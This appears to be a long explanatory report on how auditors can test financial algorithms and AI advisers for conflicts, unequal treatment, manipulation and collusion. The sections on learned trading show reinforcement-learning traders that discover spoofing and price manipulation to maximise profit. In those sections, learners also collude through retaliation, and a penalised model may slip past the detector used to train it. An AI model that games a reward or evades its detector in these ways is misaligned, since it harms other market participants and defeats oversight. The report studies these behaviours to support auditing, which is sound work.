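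Ally advertised the cash as a buffer against risk. The SEC found that Ally had considered several factors, but had chosen a 30% cash allocation partly to make up for the advisory fee it wasn't charging. Ally also told clients that it based its portfolio management on modern portfolio theory, but it applied the theory only to the other 70%. It corrected that statement in October 2022, but did not disclose the conflict of interest until August 2025.

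A matched-profile test would have found nothing here, because every client got the same 30%. Rerunning the model with the revenue removed would also have found nothing, because managers, not the model, had set the figure. To detect the problem, an auditor would have needed to apply modern portfolio theory to the whole account, as Ally's own description suggested, and see how much cash it recommended. If the answer had been far below 30%, the auditor could have asked for the emails and presentations in which managers settled on the number.

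Ally paid a $500,000 penalty to the US Treasury without admitting or denying the findings, and had to send affected clients a copy of the order. The SEC did not order Ally to repay clients or lower the cash share. *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*, a note by the law firm Stradley Ronon, explains that the case rested on an adviser's duty to disclose its conflicts, not on the broader duty of care. Of the SEC's cases against robo-advisers, these two best show that its disclosure rules can force a firm to describe a conflict but leave the client to work out what it costs.

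### Prompts and game-like features

A broker's app can favour the firm without recommending anything. In *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data*, Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw (2023) noted that customers who once got recommendations from a person may now get push notifications on their phones. If a model decides who gets which notification, and the firm judges the model by the number of trades that follow, it will target the customers who are easiest to prompt, whether or not trading is good for them.

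In the best-known case, Massachusetts's securities regulator accused Robinhood in December 2020 of using game-like features, such as digital confetti after a trade, and lists of popular stocks to get inexperienced customers to trade often. The regulator relied on a new state rule that made brokers fiduciaries, who must put the customer's interests first when they give advice. Robinhood said it did not make recommendations, and it challenged the rule in court. A judge struck the rule down in 2022, and the state's highest court restored it in August 2023. Robinhood paid $7.5 million in January 2024 in a settlement that also covered a data breach. The case established that a state can hold brokers to the stricter standard, but no court ruled on whether the confetti had made anyone trade.

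Experiments give better evidence on that question. In 2022 the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, published a trial that randomly assigned people to different versions of a simulated trading app. Those who earned points for trading made 39% more trades than the control group, although the points were worth almost nothing. Those who saw a list of the most traded stocks made 14% more trades in the listed stocks. The participants weren't risking their own savings, so the effects on real accounts could be smaller.

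Using real trading data, Barber, Huang and colleagues found in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2022) that the stocks Robinhood users bought most heavily on a given day did about 4.7% worse than expected over the next 20 trading days, which suggests that following the crowd lowers returns. We can't tell from this figure how much of the effect comes from the app and how much from the news, which also draws people to those stocks.

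The firm itself can separate them by withholding a prompt from a random group of customers. If p is the share who trade in a normal week and d the change the auditor wants to be able to detect, each group needs about

n = 2.80² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Suppose 10% of customers trade in a normal week and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 11%. If p is set to the midpoint, 10.5%, each group needs about 14,700 customers, which a large broker can find in a day. The auditor should then follow both groups for several months and compare their trading costs, returns, options holdings and borrowing. A rise in trades alone does not prove harm, because a reminder to invest a monthly deposit also produces trades.

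For the "hold steady" message, the auditor can instead compare the dates it was sent with the dates a rule based only on market volatility would have sent it. If the message was sent only after withdrawals, the firm's income was part of the trigger. The SEC accepted that a firm might still reasonably keep such a message if it was mainly meant to stop clients from overreacting, since that could benefit them.

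### Language models that favour famous companies

A chatbot adviser can also favour particular investments when nobody has paid for the preference. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,200 requests for advice on stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts and mixed portfolios. The requests varied in budget, time horizon, risk tolerance and market conditions, and left out personal traits such as age. Seven language models answered each request five times, for a total of 567,000 queries.

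Every model gave Microsoft one of its three largest stock allocations, and six gave Apple one of their two largest. The exception was Meta's Llama 3.1, which showed no preference for Apple. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus put 31.57% of its recommended stock money into Apple, which made up about 7% of the S&P 500 index of large American companies at the time. GPT-4o named Microsoft in about 83% of its answers about stocks.

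The researchers summarised this with the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. The products go in order from the least to the most recommended, xᵢ is the number of recommendations for product i, and n is the number of products:

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) × xᵢ / (n × Σ xᵢ)

If a model recommends four stocks 1, 1, 1 and 97 times, the numerator is −3 − 1 + 1 + 291 = 288, the denominator is 400, and G is 0.72. Measured by money, G for stocks averaged 0.95 across the seven models.

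That number can mislead, because n counts only products that a model recommended at least once. A model that recommended only the same three stocks, equally often, would score 0, while an adviser who sent nearly everyone to one low-cost, diversified index fund would score close to 1. The comparison between Apple's share of the recommended money and its share of the market is easier to interpret. But a beginner who buys only a handful of stocks takes on a lot of risk whichever ones they are. The prompt asked for names and amounts and forbade any explanation, so the models could not include a warning about that risk.

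Zhi and colleagues think the cause is the training data, which contain far more text about famous companies than about others. The results fit that explanation, because GPT-4o favoured Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, but so did the models of OpenAI's rivals. Four kinds of added instruction, including one to treat every group fairly, lowered the Gini index by only 0.02 on average, although the fairness instruction lowered it by 0.17 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all seven in the study.

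An auditor can test for an unpaid preference by giving the model two funds with the same fees, holdings and past returns, then swapping their names and the order in which they appear. A model that ignored the names would choose each name half the time. About 200 questions are enough to detect a preference if the model chooses one name 60% of the time. The tests for paid conflicts, which list revenue or rerun the model with the revenue removed, can't detect an unpaid preference because it has no revenue behind it.

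If a broker builds its own chatbot on a general-purpose model, the auditor should put the same questions to the original model. Suppose the original picks the broker's fund 50% of the time and the broker's version picks it 70% of the time. Then the broker's instructions or extra training added the preference, which is an ordinary conflict of interest. Zhi and colleagues warn that AI companies might one day sell prominence in their answers, as search engines do. Putting the same questions to a model before and after such a deal would show its effect.

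A model's preference for certain companies can do harm even if nobody paid for it. If millions of savers ask similar models and get the same few recommendations, their money could push up the share prices of companies that are already large. Securities law barely addresses this, since no firm has put its own interests ahead of a client's.

### The rule the SEC proposed and withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to test their technology for conflicts of interest. The proposed rule covered any technology, from a spreadsheet model to a neural network, that they used with investors to predict or guide investment behaviour. This included game-like prompts, research pages and customised news alerts, many of which do not count as recommendations under existing law. The rule excluded technology that investors don't interact with, such as order-routing systems.

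A firm would first have had to test whether each model took the firm's own interests into account, even slightly. It would then have had to decide whether this put the firm's interests ahead of investors' interests. If so, it had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and telling clients about it would not have been enough. The SEC gave the example of an adviser that earns a fee based on performance. A model that merely displays the fee is harmless if the advice would be just as good without it, but a model that rejects a good investment because the fee would be too small puts the adviser's interests first.

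The SEC suggested neutralising a model's bias towards the firm with a counterweight, which gives more weight to something that favours the investor, such as cost, but a counterweight that works for one pair of funds can fail for another. In Ana's example, counting cost twice gives the firm's own fund 6 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 5.90 and the outside fund 6 − 0.08 = 5.92, so the outside fund wins again. If the outside fund charged 0.07%, it would score 5.86 and lose, although it would still be cheaper. With these weights, the firm's fund wins until it costs twice as much as its rival. A firm that relies on a counterweight therefore needs to test it across its whole list of funds.

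Supporters of the rule argued that software can repeat the same conflicted advice to every customer at once, too fast for disclosure to keep up, whereas a human adviser with a bad incentive harms the clients they meet. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, argued in *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that firms must not put their own interests ahead of investors', whatever technology they use.

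Commissioner Hester Peirce (2023) dissented, objecting that the proposal gave up on disclosure and on investors' ability to think for themselves, was hostile to technology, and ignored whether firms could comply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the largest American business lobby, called it "entirely unworkable" and said it overlooked existing rules on recommendations. ICI, the fund industry's trade group, called it broad and noted that the commissioners had approved it by only three votes to two.

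The critics' strongest objection was that firms might not be able to comply. The SEC acknowledged that a firm might be unable to tell what is in the data behind a large language model, and that firms using such models might break the rule because they could not identify every conflict of interest. It suggested building in features that explain the model's output, but a language model's explanation of its own answer may not describe what produced it. Reruns and name-swapping tests avoid that problem because they need only the outputs. A narrower rule requiring those tests for models that choose or rank investments would have been easier to comply with.

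The case for relying on disclosure is weaker. Schwab's clients can now read that its cash share is higher than in similar strategies, but the terms do not give the difference in dollars, and clients cannot use the service without holding the cash. Peirce's informed investor would need a calculation like the one in Ana's table.

The SEC withdrew the proposed rule, along with 13 other proposals, in June 2025 under a new chair, Paul Atkins. Its withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that any future action would need a new proposal. A note by the law firm Seward & Kissel, *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers*, links the decision to Atkins's promise to Congress of longer comment periods and more attention to how rules overlap. Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, reports that the withdrawn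 proposals also included rules on cybersecurity and on outsourcing by advisers.

Investment advisers still have older duties to put clients first and to eliminate their conflicts or disclose them fully. Under a 2019 rule called Regulation Best Interest, brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation. That rule does not cover notifications that stop short of a recommendation, a gap the 2023 proposal would have closed. No federal rule specifically requires a firm to run any of the tests described here, so an outside auditor usually needs the firm's agreement to get a rerun with the revenue removed.

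## Checking whether trading models treat clients unequally

The rule the SEC withdrew did not cover the models that price and route clients' orders, and clients can rarely see how those models treat them. When two clients request the same trade at the same moment, a dealer may quote them different prices, make one wait longer, or turn one away.

### How a dealer predicts which orders will cost it money

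A dealer sells at a slightly higher price than it buys at. It earns this gap, called the spread, unless the market moves against it before it can close the position. Dealers call an order toxic if they are likely to lose money on it this way.

In *Detecting Toxic Flow*, Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt (2023) built a neural network that estimates the chance that a trade is toxic, meaning that the client could close it at a profit within a set time. They used 462,023 euro-dollar trades that six clients made with LMAX Broker, a currency firm, between June and October 2022. Most of the network's 183 inputs describe the market, such as its recent volatility, but some describe the client, including the share of their past trades that were toxic. If the estimated chance is low enough, the broker keeps the trade on its own books, known as internalising. Otherwise it covers itself with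 an identical trade in the market.

The typical toxic trade lost the broker about $70 per million euros, and the typical harmless one earned about $80. If these medians were averages, keeping a trade would pay whenever its chance p of being toxic satisfied

80 × (1 − p) > 70 × p

which means p below about 53%.

How many trades count as toxic depends heavily on the time allowed. At LMAX it was 6.6% within one second, 38.2% within ten seconds and 69% within a minute. Much of the increase is luck. If prices move at random, the researchers show, the chance that a trade turns toxic within G seconds is

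2 × (1 − Φ(s / (σ√G)))

where s is the spread, σ is the typical price move in one second, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If s is three times σ, this gives 34% within ten seconds and 70% within a minute, close to the real figures, for clients who know nothing. Within one second it gives only 0.3%, so luck of this kind cannot explain most of the fast losses. A dealer that rated clients over a full minute would therefore penalise many of them for chance, and an auditor should ask which window the model uses.

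The auditor should also ask whether the dealer rates trades or clients. Cartea and colleagues tested a benchmark that used only the running share of past trades that had turned toxic, because firms commonly treat toxicity as a fixed trait of the client. It did about as well as a coin toss. But their own model got much worse when they removed the client's identity and history, so client data can be useful in a model that also uses market data.

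In this study the broker uses the prediction only to decide what to do after the trade, so it doesn't change what the client pays. But a dealer can use the same prediction to set the price, delay the answer or reject the order.

### Protection or overcharging

Sorting orders by how informed the trader is can help ordinary clients. Suppose one order in five comes from a trader who knows that a share is about to move by 1 cent. A dealer that cannot tell the orders apart has to charge everyone 0.2 cents a share to break even, while one that can could charge the other four clients almost nothing. This is the main reason dealers pay for retail order flow and often fill those orders at slightly better than the public price.

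But the dealer doesn't have to pass the saving on. A client who sees only one quote can't tell whether it is a good one, and a model that can identify informed traders can probably also identify clients who don't compare prices.

The best evidence that dealers charge less sophisticated clients more comes from companies that buy currency forwards, contracts that fix an exchange rate for a later date. *Discriminatory pricing of over-the-counter derivatives* (Hau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) used EU regulatory records of 556,297 euro-dollar forwards between 204 dealers and 10,062 non-financial firms. In the final version, the median client pays 10.9 pips more than blue-chip companies because it is less sophisticated. A pip here is $0.0001 per euro, so the difference is $1,090 on a €1 million contract.

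In the 2017 version of their paper, Hau and colleagues found that clients who dealt with only one dealer paid 17.5 pips on average, those with four dealers paid about 5, and those with five or more paid around 2. Adjusting for the contract's size and length, the dealer and the time of day hardly changed how much prices varied across clients. They found no sign that clients with weaker credit paid more.

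Dealers' efforts to protect themselves against informed traders can't explain this pattern. A small importer hedging an invoice is much less likely to know where the euro is heading than a multinational with a trading desk, so a dealer that set prices by its risk of loss would give the importer the better price. The gap disappeared when clients used platforms that request quotes from several dealers at once, which suggests that weak competition caused it. But only 12% of the firms used these platforms, and they may differ from the rest in ways the data don't capture. The records also don't include whether a person or a model set each price.

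### Rejecting a trade after the price moves

The prices that currency dealers stream to clients are often not firm offers. Dealers may use a practice called last look, which the *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021) defines as a final chance to accept or reject a trade after the client has requested it at the quoted price. The report is from the Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), which maintains the industry's code of conduct.

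Suppose a client asks to buy €1 million at 1.1000, and the dealer waits a fraction of a second before answering. If the rate rises to 1.1003, the euros cost $300 more than the client offered, so the dealer rejects the request and the client has to buy at the new price. If the rate falls to 1.0997, the dealer accepts at 1.1000 and keeps the $300 difference, so the client doesn't benefit from the lower rate.

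In November 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services fined Barclays $150 million over its Last Look system, which briefly held clients' orders before accepting or rejecting them. According to *NYDFS Cracks Down on Last Look* by the law firm Steptoe, which quotes the findings, the regulator accepted that last look can protect a dealer from traders who exploit tiny delays in its prices, but objected that Barclays had used it "as a general filter" against any order that looked unprofitable after the wait. Barclays argued that it was guarding against toxic trading, but the regulator found that the bank had used the system "broadly and indiscriminately" from at least 2009 through 2014, CFO reported. When clients asked why their trades were rejected, Barclays did not disclose the real reason, according to The Independent. The bank also agreed to part with the head of the trading business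 involved (DW's *Additional forex scandal fine for Barclays* (2015)).

Barclays made the check symmetric in September and October 2014, so that it also rejected trades when the price had moved far enough against the client. But it forgot one of its platforms, and the one-sided check still applied to 7% of its volume until August 2015, according to London South East's *Barclays Pays USD150 Million Over Foreign Exchange Trading Probe*. A test of all the bank's trading together could easily have missed a fault that size, so an auditor should test each platform separately.

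Last look remains legal and common. Under the industry code, since December 2017, dealers should not trade on a client's request while they are deciding whether to accept it (GFXC (2017)). *From BAML to UBS*, in the trade magazine *Risk*, sets out both sides of the dispute over whether dealers should be allowed to wait at all. Critics argue that once a dealer has finished its checks, the only reason to wait is to watch the price move. Banks reply that some clients trade only when they can see that a quote is out of date, and others send the same order to many dealers at once. That justifies delaying those clients' requests, but not everyone's. Barclays later became the eighth dealer in six months to drop its extra waiting time, according to FX Markets' *Barclays scraps additional hold time on last look*.

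### Sorting traders in a private venue

Pension funds and other large investors often trade in dark pools, private venues that don't display orders. A fund can sell a million shares there without alerting the market, but it may trade with a fast trader who detects the large order and profits from it. Some dark pools therefore score their users and let each user choose whom to avoid.

Barclays ran the second-largest American dark pool for stocks. BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Barclays and Credit Suisse SEC Dark Pools Settlement* (2016) reprints the summary of the SEC's order. Barclays' Liquidity Profiling tool sorted users into categories from 0 (most aggressive) to 5 (least aggressive), and users could block categories they didn't want to trade with.

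Barclays staff sometimes overrode the tool. Most overrides moved users into more aggressive categories, which did not harm clients trying to avoid aggressive traders. But staff also moved some users, including Barclays' own market-making desk, from the most aggressive categories, 0 and 1, to the safest, so funds that had blocked 0 and 1 still traded with them. Barclays also removed its largest aggressive user from a marketing chart that supposedly showed the top 100 participants, and it did not run the weekly checks for toxic trading that it had advertised.

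According to the SEC's *Barclays, Credit Suisse Charged With Dark Pool Violations* (2016), Barclays admitted wrongdoing and paid $35 million each to the SEC and New York's attorney general. Credit Suisse settled a parallel case without admitting or denying the findings. It had described its scoring of users as objective, although the scores included significant subjective elements.

An auditor can test a system like this by recalculating every user's category from the trading records and listing each case where the official category differs, along with who changed it and why. For funds that blocked the aggressive categories, the auditor can also measure how far the price moved against them in the second after each trade. If these funds lost as much to some "safe" users as other funds lost to users in category 0, those users are in the wrong category.

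### Choosing between price feeds

American retail brokers send most of their customers' stock orders to wholesalers, dealers that fill them in bulk. Citadel Securities, one of the largest wholesalers, received prices from a consolidated public feed and from direct feeds that exchanges sell. The direct feeds arrive a few thousandths of a second earlier and include orders for fewer than 100 shares, which the public feed left out.

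The SEC (2017) order describes two Citadel algorithms, FastFill and SmartProvide, that acted when the public and direct price feeds differed. If the public feed offered a share at $10.01 while a direct feed showed $10.00, FastFill immediately filled a customer's buy order based on the public price. Citadel usually took a small amount off that price, but often less than the one-cent difference it could see. If the public feed showed $10.01 and a direct feed showed $10.02, SmartProvide posted a buy order at a price such as $10.00 and waited for a maximum of one to five seconds. About 18% of the shares it handled were filled this way, at a better price, but some of the other orders got a worse price than they would have received immediately.

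FastFill filled about 2.7 million orders between June 2008 and January 2010. Many larger orders gained from it, while many small ones lost. If the market offers 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $10.01 and 800 at $10.02, buying 1,000 shares there costs $10,017, but FastFill would sell them all for $10,010. A customer who wants only 100 shares would pay $1,001 through FastFill instead of $1,000 in the market. An auditor who compared only the average result across all shares could conclude that FastFill helped customers, so auditors need to split results by order size.

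The two algorithms handled only 0.6% of the orders that Citadel's wholesale business received. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), a Columbia law school site, doubted that wholesalers earn much from gaps between the two kinds of feed, citing an industry study in which the feeds matched 99.9% of the time for most stocks. Citadel paid $22.7 million without admitting or denying the findings, and had already stopped using both algorithms.

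Citadel's violation was telling brokers that a market order would trade at the best price available in the marketplace. The SEC did not find that Citadel had broken a rule against treating orders differently. The other two cases were also largely about what Barclays had told its clients or left out. A dealer that accurately describes its unequal treatment may therefore be within the law, and an auditor who wants to know what the treatment costs has to measure it.

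### Measuring prices and rejections

The auditor needs a log of every request, including the rejected ones, because a list of completed trades would show nothing of last look. Each entry should give the client, the size, the quoted price, the outcome and the time to the millisecond. The auditor can then use the formula from Hau and colleagues to work out what each trade cost the client in pips:

cost = d × (f − m) × 10,000

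Here f is the price the client got, m is the midpoint between the market's buying and selling prices at that moment, and d is 1 if the client bought and −1 if the client sold. A client who buys euros at 1.0500 when the midpoint is 1.0450 pays 50 pips.

The benchmark m should be the best price on any feed the model received. Citadel always filled the orders it internalised at the public feed's price or better, so FastFill would have passed any test against that feed. For currencies, the auditor can check the benchmark against trades between dealers. Hau and colleagues did this and found a median difference of a hundredth of a pip.

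Suppose a dealer has 200 investment funds and 200 small importers as clients, and each group sends 10,000 requests for €100,000 in a month. The funds pay 2 pips on average and the importers 5, a gap of 3 pips, or $30 a trade. Trades by one client tend to resemble one another, so the auditor should compare client averages instead of single trades. If those averages have a standard deviation of 10 pips, the standard error of the gap is

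10 × √(2 / 200) = 1 pip

The gap is statistically significant, but its true size could be from about 1 to 5 pips. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 pips, so a dealer with far fewer clients would need several months of records.

The auditor then checks whether protection against losses could justify the gap. For each trade, the auditor measures the markout, which is how far the market moved in the client's favour over the next ten seconds. Suppose it averages 0.8 pips for the funds and 0.1 for the importers. A dealer covering its losses would charge the funds 0.7 pips more. It actually charges them 3 pips less, which leaves 3.7 pips that protection cannot explain. Real trades also differ in size and length, so the auditor would have to compare similar ones.

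For rejections, the auditor groups requests by what the price did while the dealer was waiting. The importers' requests might look like this:

| Price move during the wait | Requests | Rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pip or more against the dealer | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Less than 1 pip either way | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| 1 pip or more against the client | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

Although the overall rejection rate of 4.9% would not look alarming, the rates in the first and last rows differ by 39 percentage points, whereas a symmetric rule would give similar rates. The standard error of the difference is 1.6 points. Even if clustering by client made the true error five times larger, chance would not plausibly explain the difference.

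If the moves in those two rows average 2 pips, each is worth $20. The 400 rejections cost the importers $8,000, and the 10 in the other direction saved them $200, a net loss of $7,800 for the month. The 3-pip price gap costs them about $285,000 on the 9,510 trades that went through. For these clients, the one-sided rejections are a much smaller problem than the price gap, though a large fund that pays a fraction of a pip per trade might care more about the rejections.

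The auditor should make the same table for the funds, because a rule can be symmetric within each group and still reject importers four times as often as funds after equal price moves. The auditor should also compare waiting times. Random price moves grow with the square root of time, so making a client wait four times as long doubles the typical move and pushes more requests over the threshold.

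Another test uses price moves in the 30 seconds before a client's request. If the euro has just risen, a client who wants to sell euros should get the new, higher price, but a dealer could still quote the old one. Hau and colleagues found that dealers tended not to pass on recent moves that would have helped the client, except on platforms where several dealers compete. An auditor can compare the average cost after moves that favour the client with the average cost after moves of the same size against the client.

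An auditor with access to a dealer's pricing model can run a more direct test, a version of the matched-profile test for trading. The auditor replays a day's requests with each client's identity and trading history swapped for another's, and records how the price, the wait and the decision change. Without that access, a client can still log its own requests and compare them with an independent price feed, but only the dealer or a regulator can compare one client with another. An importer that can't do any of this can at least ask several dealers for quotes at the same time.

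## Testing trading models for manipulation, collusion and insider dealing

Unlike a dealer that overcharges an importer, a trading model that distorts prices harms people who have never dealt with the firm.

A person can deliberately use a trading model for forbidden conduct, like the spoofer who posted buy orders he meant to cancel just as Ana wanted to buy, or a model trained only to make money can learn such conduct because it is profitable. The orders that reach the exchange may look exactly the same in both cases, and only the firm's records differ. If the model learned the conduct in training, the records show only an ordinary profit target, so an auditor should test the model's behaviour first and look for its origin afterwards. If the firm kept copies of the model from different stages of training, the auditor can run the same test on each copy to find when the conduct appeared.

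### Learning to manipulate

American commodities law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Cancelling an order is not suspicious in itself, because honest dealers routinely cancel orders as prices change.

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, gave a simulated trader a ready-made spoofing action and studied when the trader would choose it. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, instead gave a trader only ordinary actions, such as buying, selling, bidding slightly below the market price and cancelling. The simulated market had about 1,000 other traders, including ten fast ones that predicted prices from the orders waiting in the market. Byrd's trader used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). Q-learning estimates what each action is worth in each situation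 and adjusts the estimate after every result. The trader's reward was its profit, less a small fee for each message to the exchange.

Byrd also trained a neural network to detect spoofing by scoring twenty consecutive orders and cancellations from one trader on a scale from 0 (normal) to 1 (spoofing).

| Trader | Average daily profit | Average result for the fast traders | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
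| Honest rule written by hand | $517 | −$1,654 | 0.00 |
| Learner that cannot cancel orders | $405 | −$1,776 | 0.00 |
| Spoofing rule written by hand | $48,627 | −$158,853 | 0.84 |
| Learner with all actions | $61,764 | −$756,587 | 0.76 |
| Learner with all actions and a penalty | $19,987 | −$86,130 | 0.07 |

The learner that could cancel orders made about 150 times as much as the one that could not, mainly at the expense of the fast traders, although nobody had told it to mislead them.

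The penalty in the last row multiplies the reward from each profitable sale by one minus the detector's score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.75 counts as $250. Byrd concludes that the penalised learner stayed profitable without spoofing, but the table gives some reason to doubt this. Compared with the honest rule, the learner still earned about 40 times as much, and the fast traders lost about 50 times as much to it. It may have found a legitimate strategy that the honest rule lacked, or a milder form of spoofing that the detector doesn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the penalty can only inhibit what the detector recognises, so an auditor should never test a model with the same detector that the firm used to train it.

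One test avoids detectors altogether. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, made a learner begin and end each run holding nothing, in a simulated market where the price had no trend. If v is the number of shares it buys in each step (negative when it sells) and S the price it gets, then

Σ v = 0 and profit = −Σ (v × S)

A trader with no forecast and no final position can make money on average only through its own effect on the price. Suppose a model trading under these conditions earns an average of $50 over 400 runs, with a standard deviation of $400. The standard error is $400 / √400, or $20, so the average profit is 2.5 standard errors above zero and is unlikely to be due to chance.

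The learner in this study found profitable manipulation without any description of how the market worked, even from fairly little training data. It failed when prices were very volatile, as did the other methods tested. The researchers had also built the opportunity into the simulator. Doubling the size of a trade raised its lasting effect on the price by only about 7%, and a trader can exploit that. If the lasting effect is proportional to size, the opportunity disappears and a model prone to manipulation would pass the test. The auditor needs to fit the simulator to the firm's own trading records, then repeat the test with several plausible price responses.

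### India's case against Jane Street

The largest current dispute over alleged manipulation by an algorithmic trading firm is about a trading strategy rather than model drift. In July 2025 SEBI, India's securities regulator, issued an interim order barring the American firm Jane Street from the country's markets. SEBI alleged that on days when options on Nifty Bank, an index of Indian bank shares, were about to expire, the firm bought bank shares and futures in the morning, which pushed the index up. Meanwhile, it allegedly built a much larger options position that would gain if the index fell, then sold the shares and futures later in the day. SEBI impounded about 48.4 billion rupees (roughly $570 million) in alleged unlawful gains. Jane Street deposited the money, and SEBI lifted the ban later that month.

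Jane Street denies manipulation and has described the trading as ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying in one market and selling in another to profit from a price gap. According to SEBI, the options position on January 17, 2024 was about seven times as large as the purchases of shares and futures. Arbitrage normally has two sides of similar size, so it doesn't readily explain the excess. The mismatch doesn't prove manipulation, though, because a firm that thinks options are mispriced may choose to hedge only part of its position.

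An auditor can add up positions across all related markets and look for trades that lose money day after day while a linked position gains more. If a model placed the trades, the auditor can rerun it with the linked position deleted from its inputs. If the losing trades stop, the model was making them either to affect the linked position's value or to hedge it. To tell which, the auditor can check whether the trades reduced the firm's overall risk, as a hedge should.

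A dispute over documents has held up the case for more than a year. Jane Street went to the Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2025, complaining that SEBI was withholding material it needed for its defence (Moneycontrol, *SAT से Jane Street को मिली आंशिक राहत*, 2026, in Hindi). In September 2026 it told the tribunal that surveillance reports by India's National Stock Exchange and SEBI's own inquiries had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). SEBI replied in October that the firm had enough material and should explain its trading (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). On December 9 the tribunal ordered SEBI to hand over some of the documents (Business Today, *Jane Street gets partial relief*, 2026), but the ruling does not settle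 whether the firm manipulated prices.

SEBI has acted against two related Indian entities over a similar alleged pattern in smaller, less traded stocks, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

### Collusion without an agreement

Rival traders collude when they hold back from competing so that all of them earn more. Suppose two traders both know that a share now priced at $100 will be worth $112 by the end of the day. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by $1, and both pay the resulting price for all their shares.

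| | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | $108 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 each | $106 | $18,000 each |
| One holds back, one does not | 3,000 and 4,500 | $107.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

When both traders hold back, the people who sell to them get $2 a share less, and the price becomes a less accurate guide to what the share is worth. But each trader can earn more in the short run by no longer holding back. Members of human cartels usually need to talk to one another to prevent that.

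Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two Q-learning traders into a simulated market of this kind, together with a dealer that sets prices and other investors, some of whom trade at random. Each learner sees the true value of the asset, along with the previous period's price and value. It never sees the other learner's orders. After each trade it updates its estimate Q of what order x is worth in situation s:

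Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × best Q in the next situation]

Here π is the profit it just made, α (0.01) is how much weight it gives to new results, and ρ (0.95) is how much it values future profit. The researchers measured collusion by where the learners' profit fell between the two benchmarks:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the example, a profit of $17,500 each would give a Δ of 0.75. The average Δ was well above 0 at every level of random trading tested, and the learners reached it in different ways.

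When there is little random trading, the learners can tell from the price whether somebody bought too much. They learn to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. If one of them departs from this pattern, the price jumps, both trade aggressively for a while, and its gain disappears. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy and had already described it among human firms.

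When there is a lot of random trading, prices are too noisy for this to work, and the learners hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a bold order is truly worth 20 and a cautious one 18. After a run of bad luck, the learner may estimate the bold order's value at 17. It then switches to the cautious order and rarely tries the bold one again, so the mistake stays. If good luck raises the estimate to 23, the learner keeps using the bold order and the estimate drifts back to 20. Only the underestimates last, and they affect bold orders most because those gain and lose the most from random trading. Both learners end up too cautious, and each profits from the other's caution. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

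### Whether real trading models would collude

The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle. If a period lasted one second of the American trading day, that would be between about three and 8,500 years. Yang (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a set of conference slides discussing the paper of the same title, asks whether anyone trains a trading model for so long, and whether there are enough observations to do it when market conditions keep changing. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train models in simulated markets before trading with real money. This answers the objection about time, but a model that learned to cooperate with simulated rivals would meet different ones in the real market and might not cooperate with them.

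More recent work further weakens the objection about time. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained pairs of models to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten steps, as two funds might when both need to exit a position. Each pair trained for 40,000 rounds, or 400,000 steps, far fewer than in the earlier study. In all ten pairs, both models sold at a lower cost than competition would produce, by selling more slowly at first.

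The researchers then forced one model to break ranks on its first trade and let the other respond. Let B be the first model's total cost when nobody breaks ranks, N its cost when it breaks ranks and the other model carries on as before, and R its cost when the other model responds as it has learned to:

gain from breaking ranks = B − N

loss from the response = R − N

Deviating isn't profitable if the loss (R − N) is at least as large as the gain (B − N), which means R is at least B. If B is 100, N is 97 and R is 102, the gain is 3 and the loss is 5. The loss was larger in all 10,000 test cases. The second model responded by selling faster, although nearby selling plans would have earned it more and cost the first model less. That makes retaliation a better explanation than ordinary profit-seeking.

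The simulated market had only two traders and almost no random price movement, the conditions most favourable to this kind of collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of pricing by language models, notes that nearly all research on algorithmic collusion uses firms that run the same algorithm, usually only two. It adds that theory and laboratory experiments indicate that collusion gets harder with more firms. Dou and colleagues also found less collusion with more traders.

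*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) cites research on a real market outside finance, German petrol stations, where margins rose in places with two stations once both had adopted pricing algorithms. But petrol stations display their prices and have few rivals, unlike the many anonymous traders in a busy stock. Collusion between trading models is most plausible in thinly traded assets where two or three firms do most of the business, and an auditor with limited time should start there.

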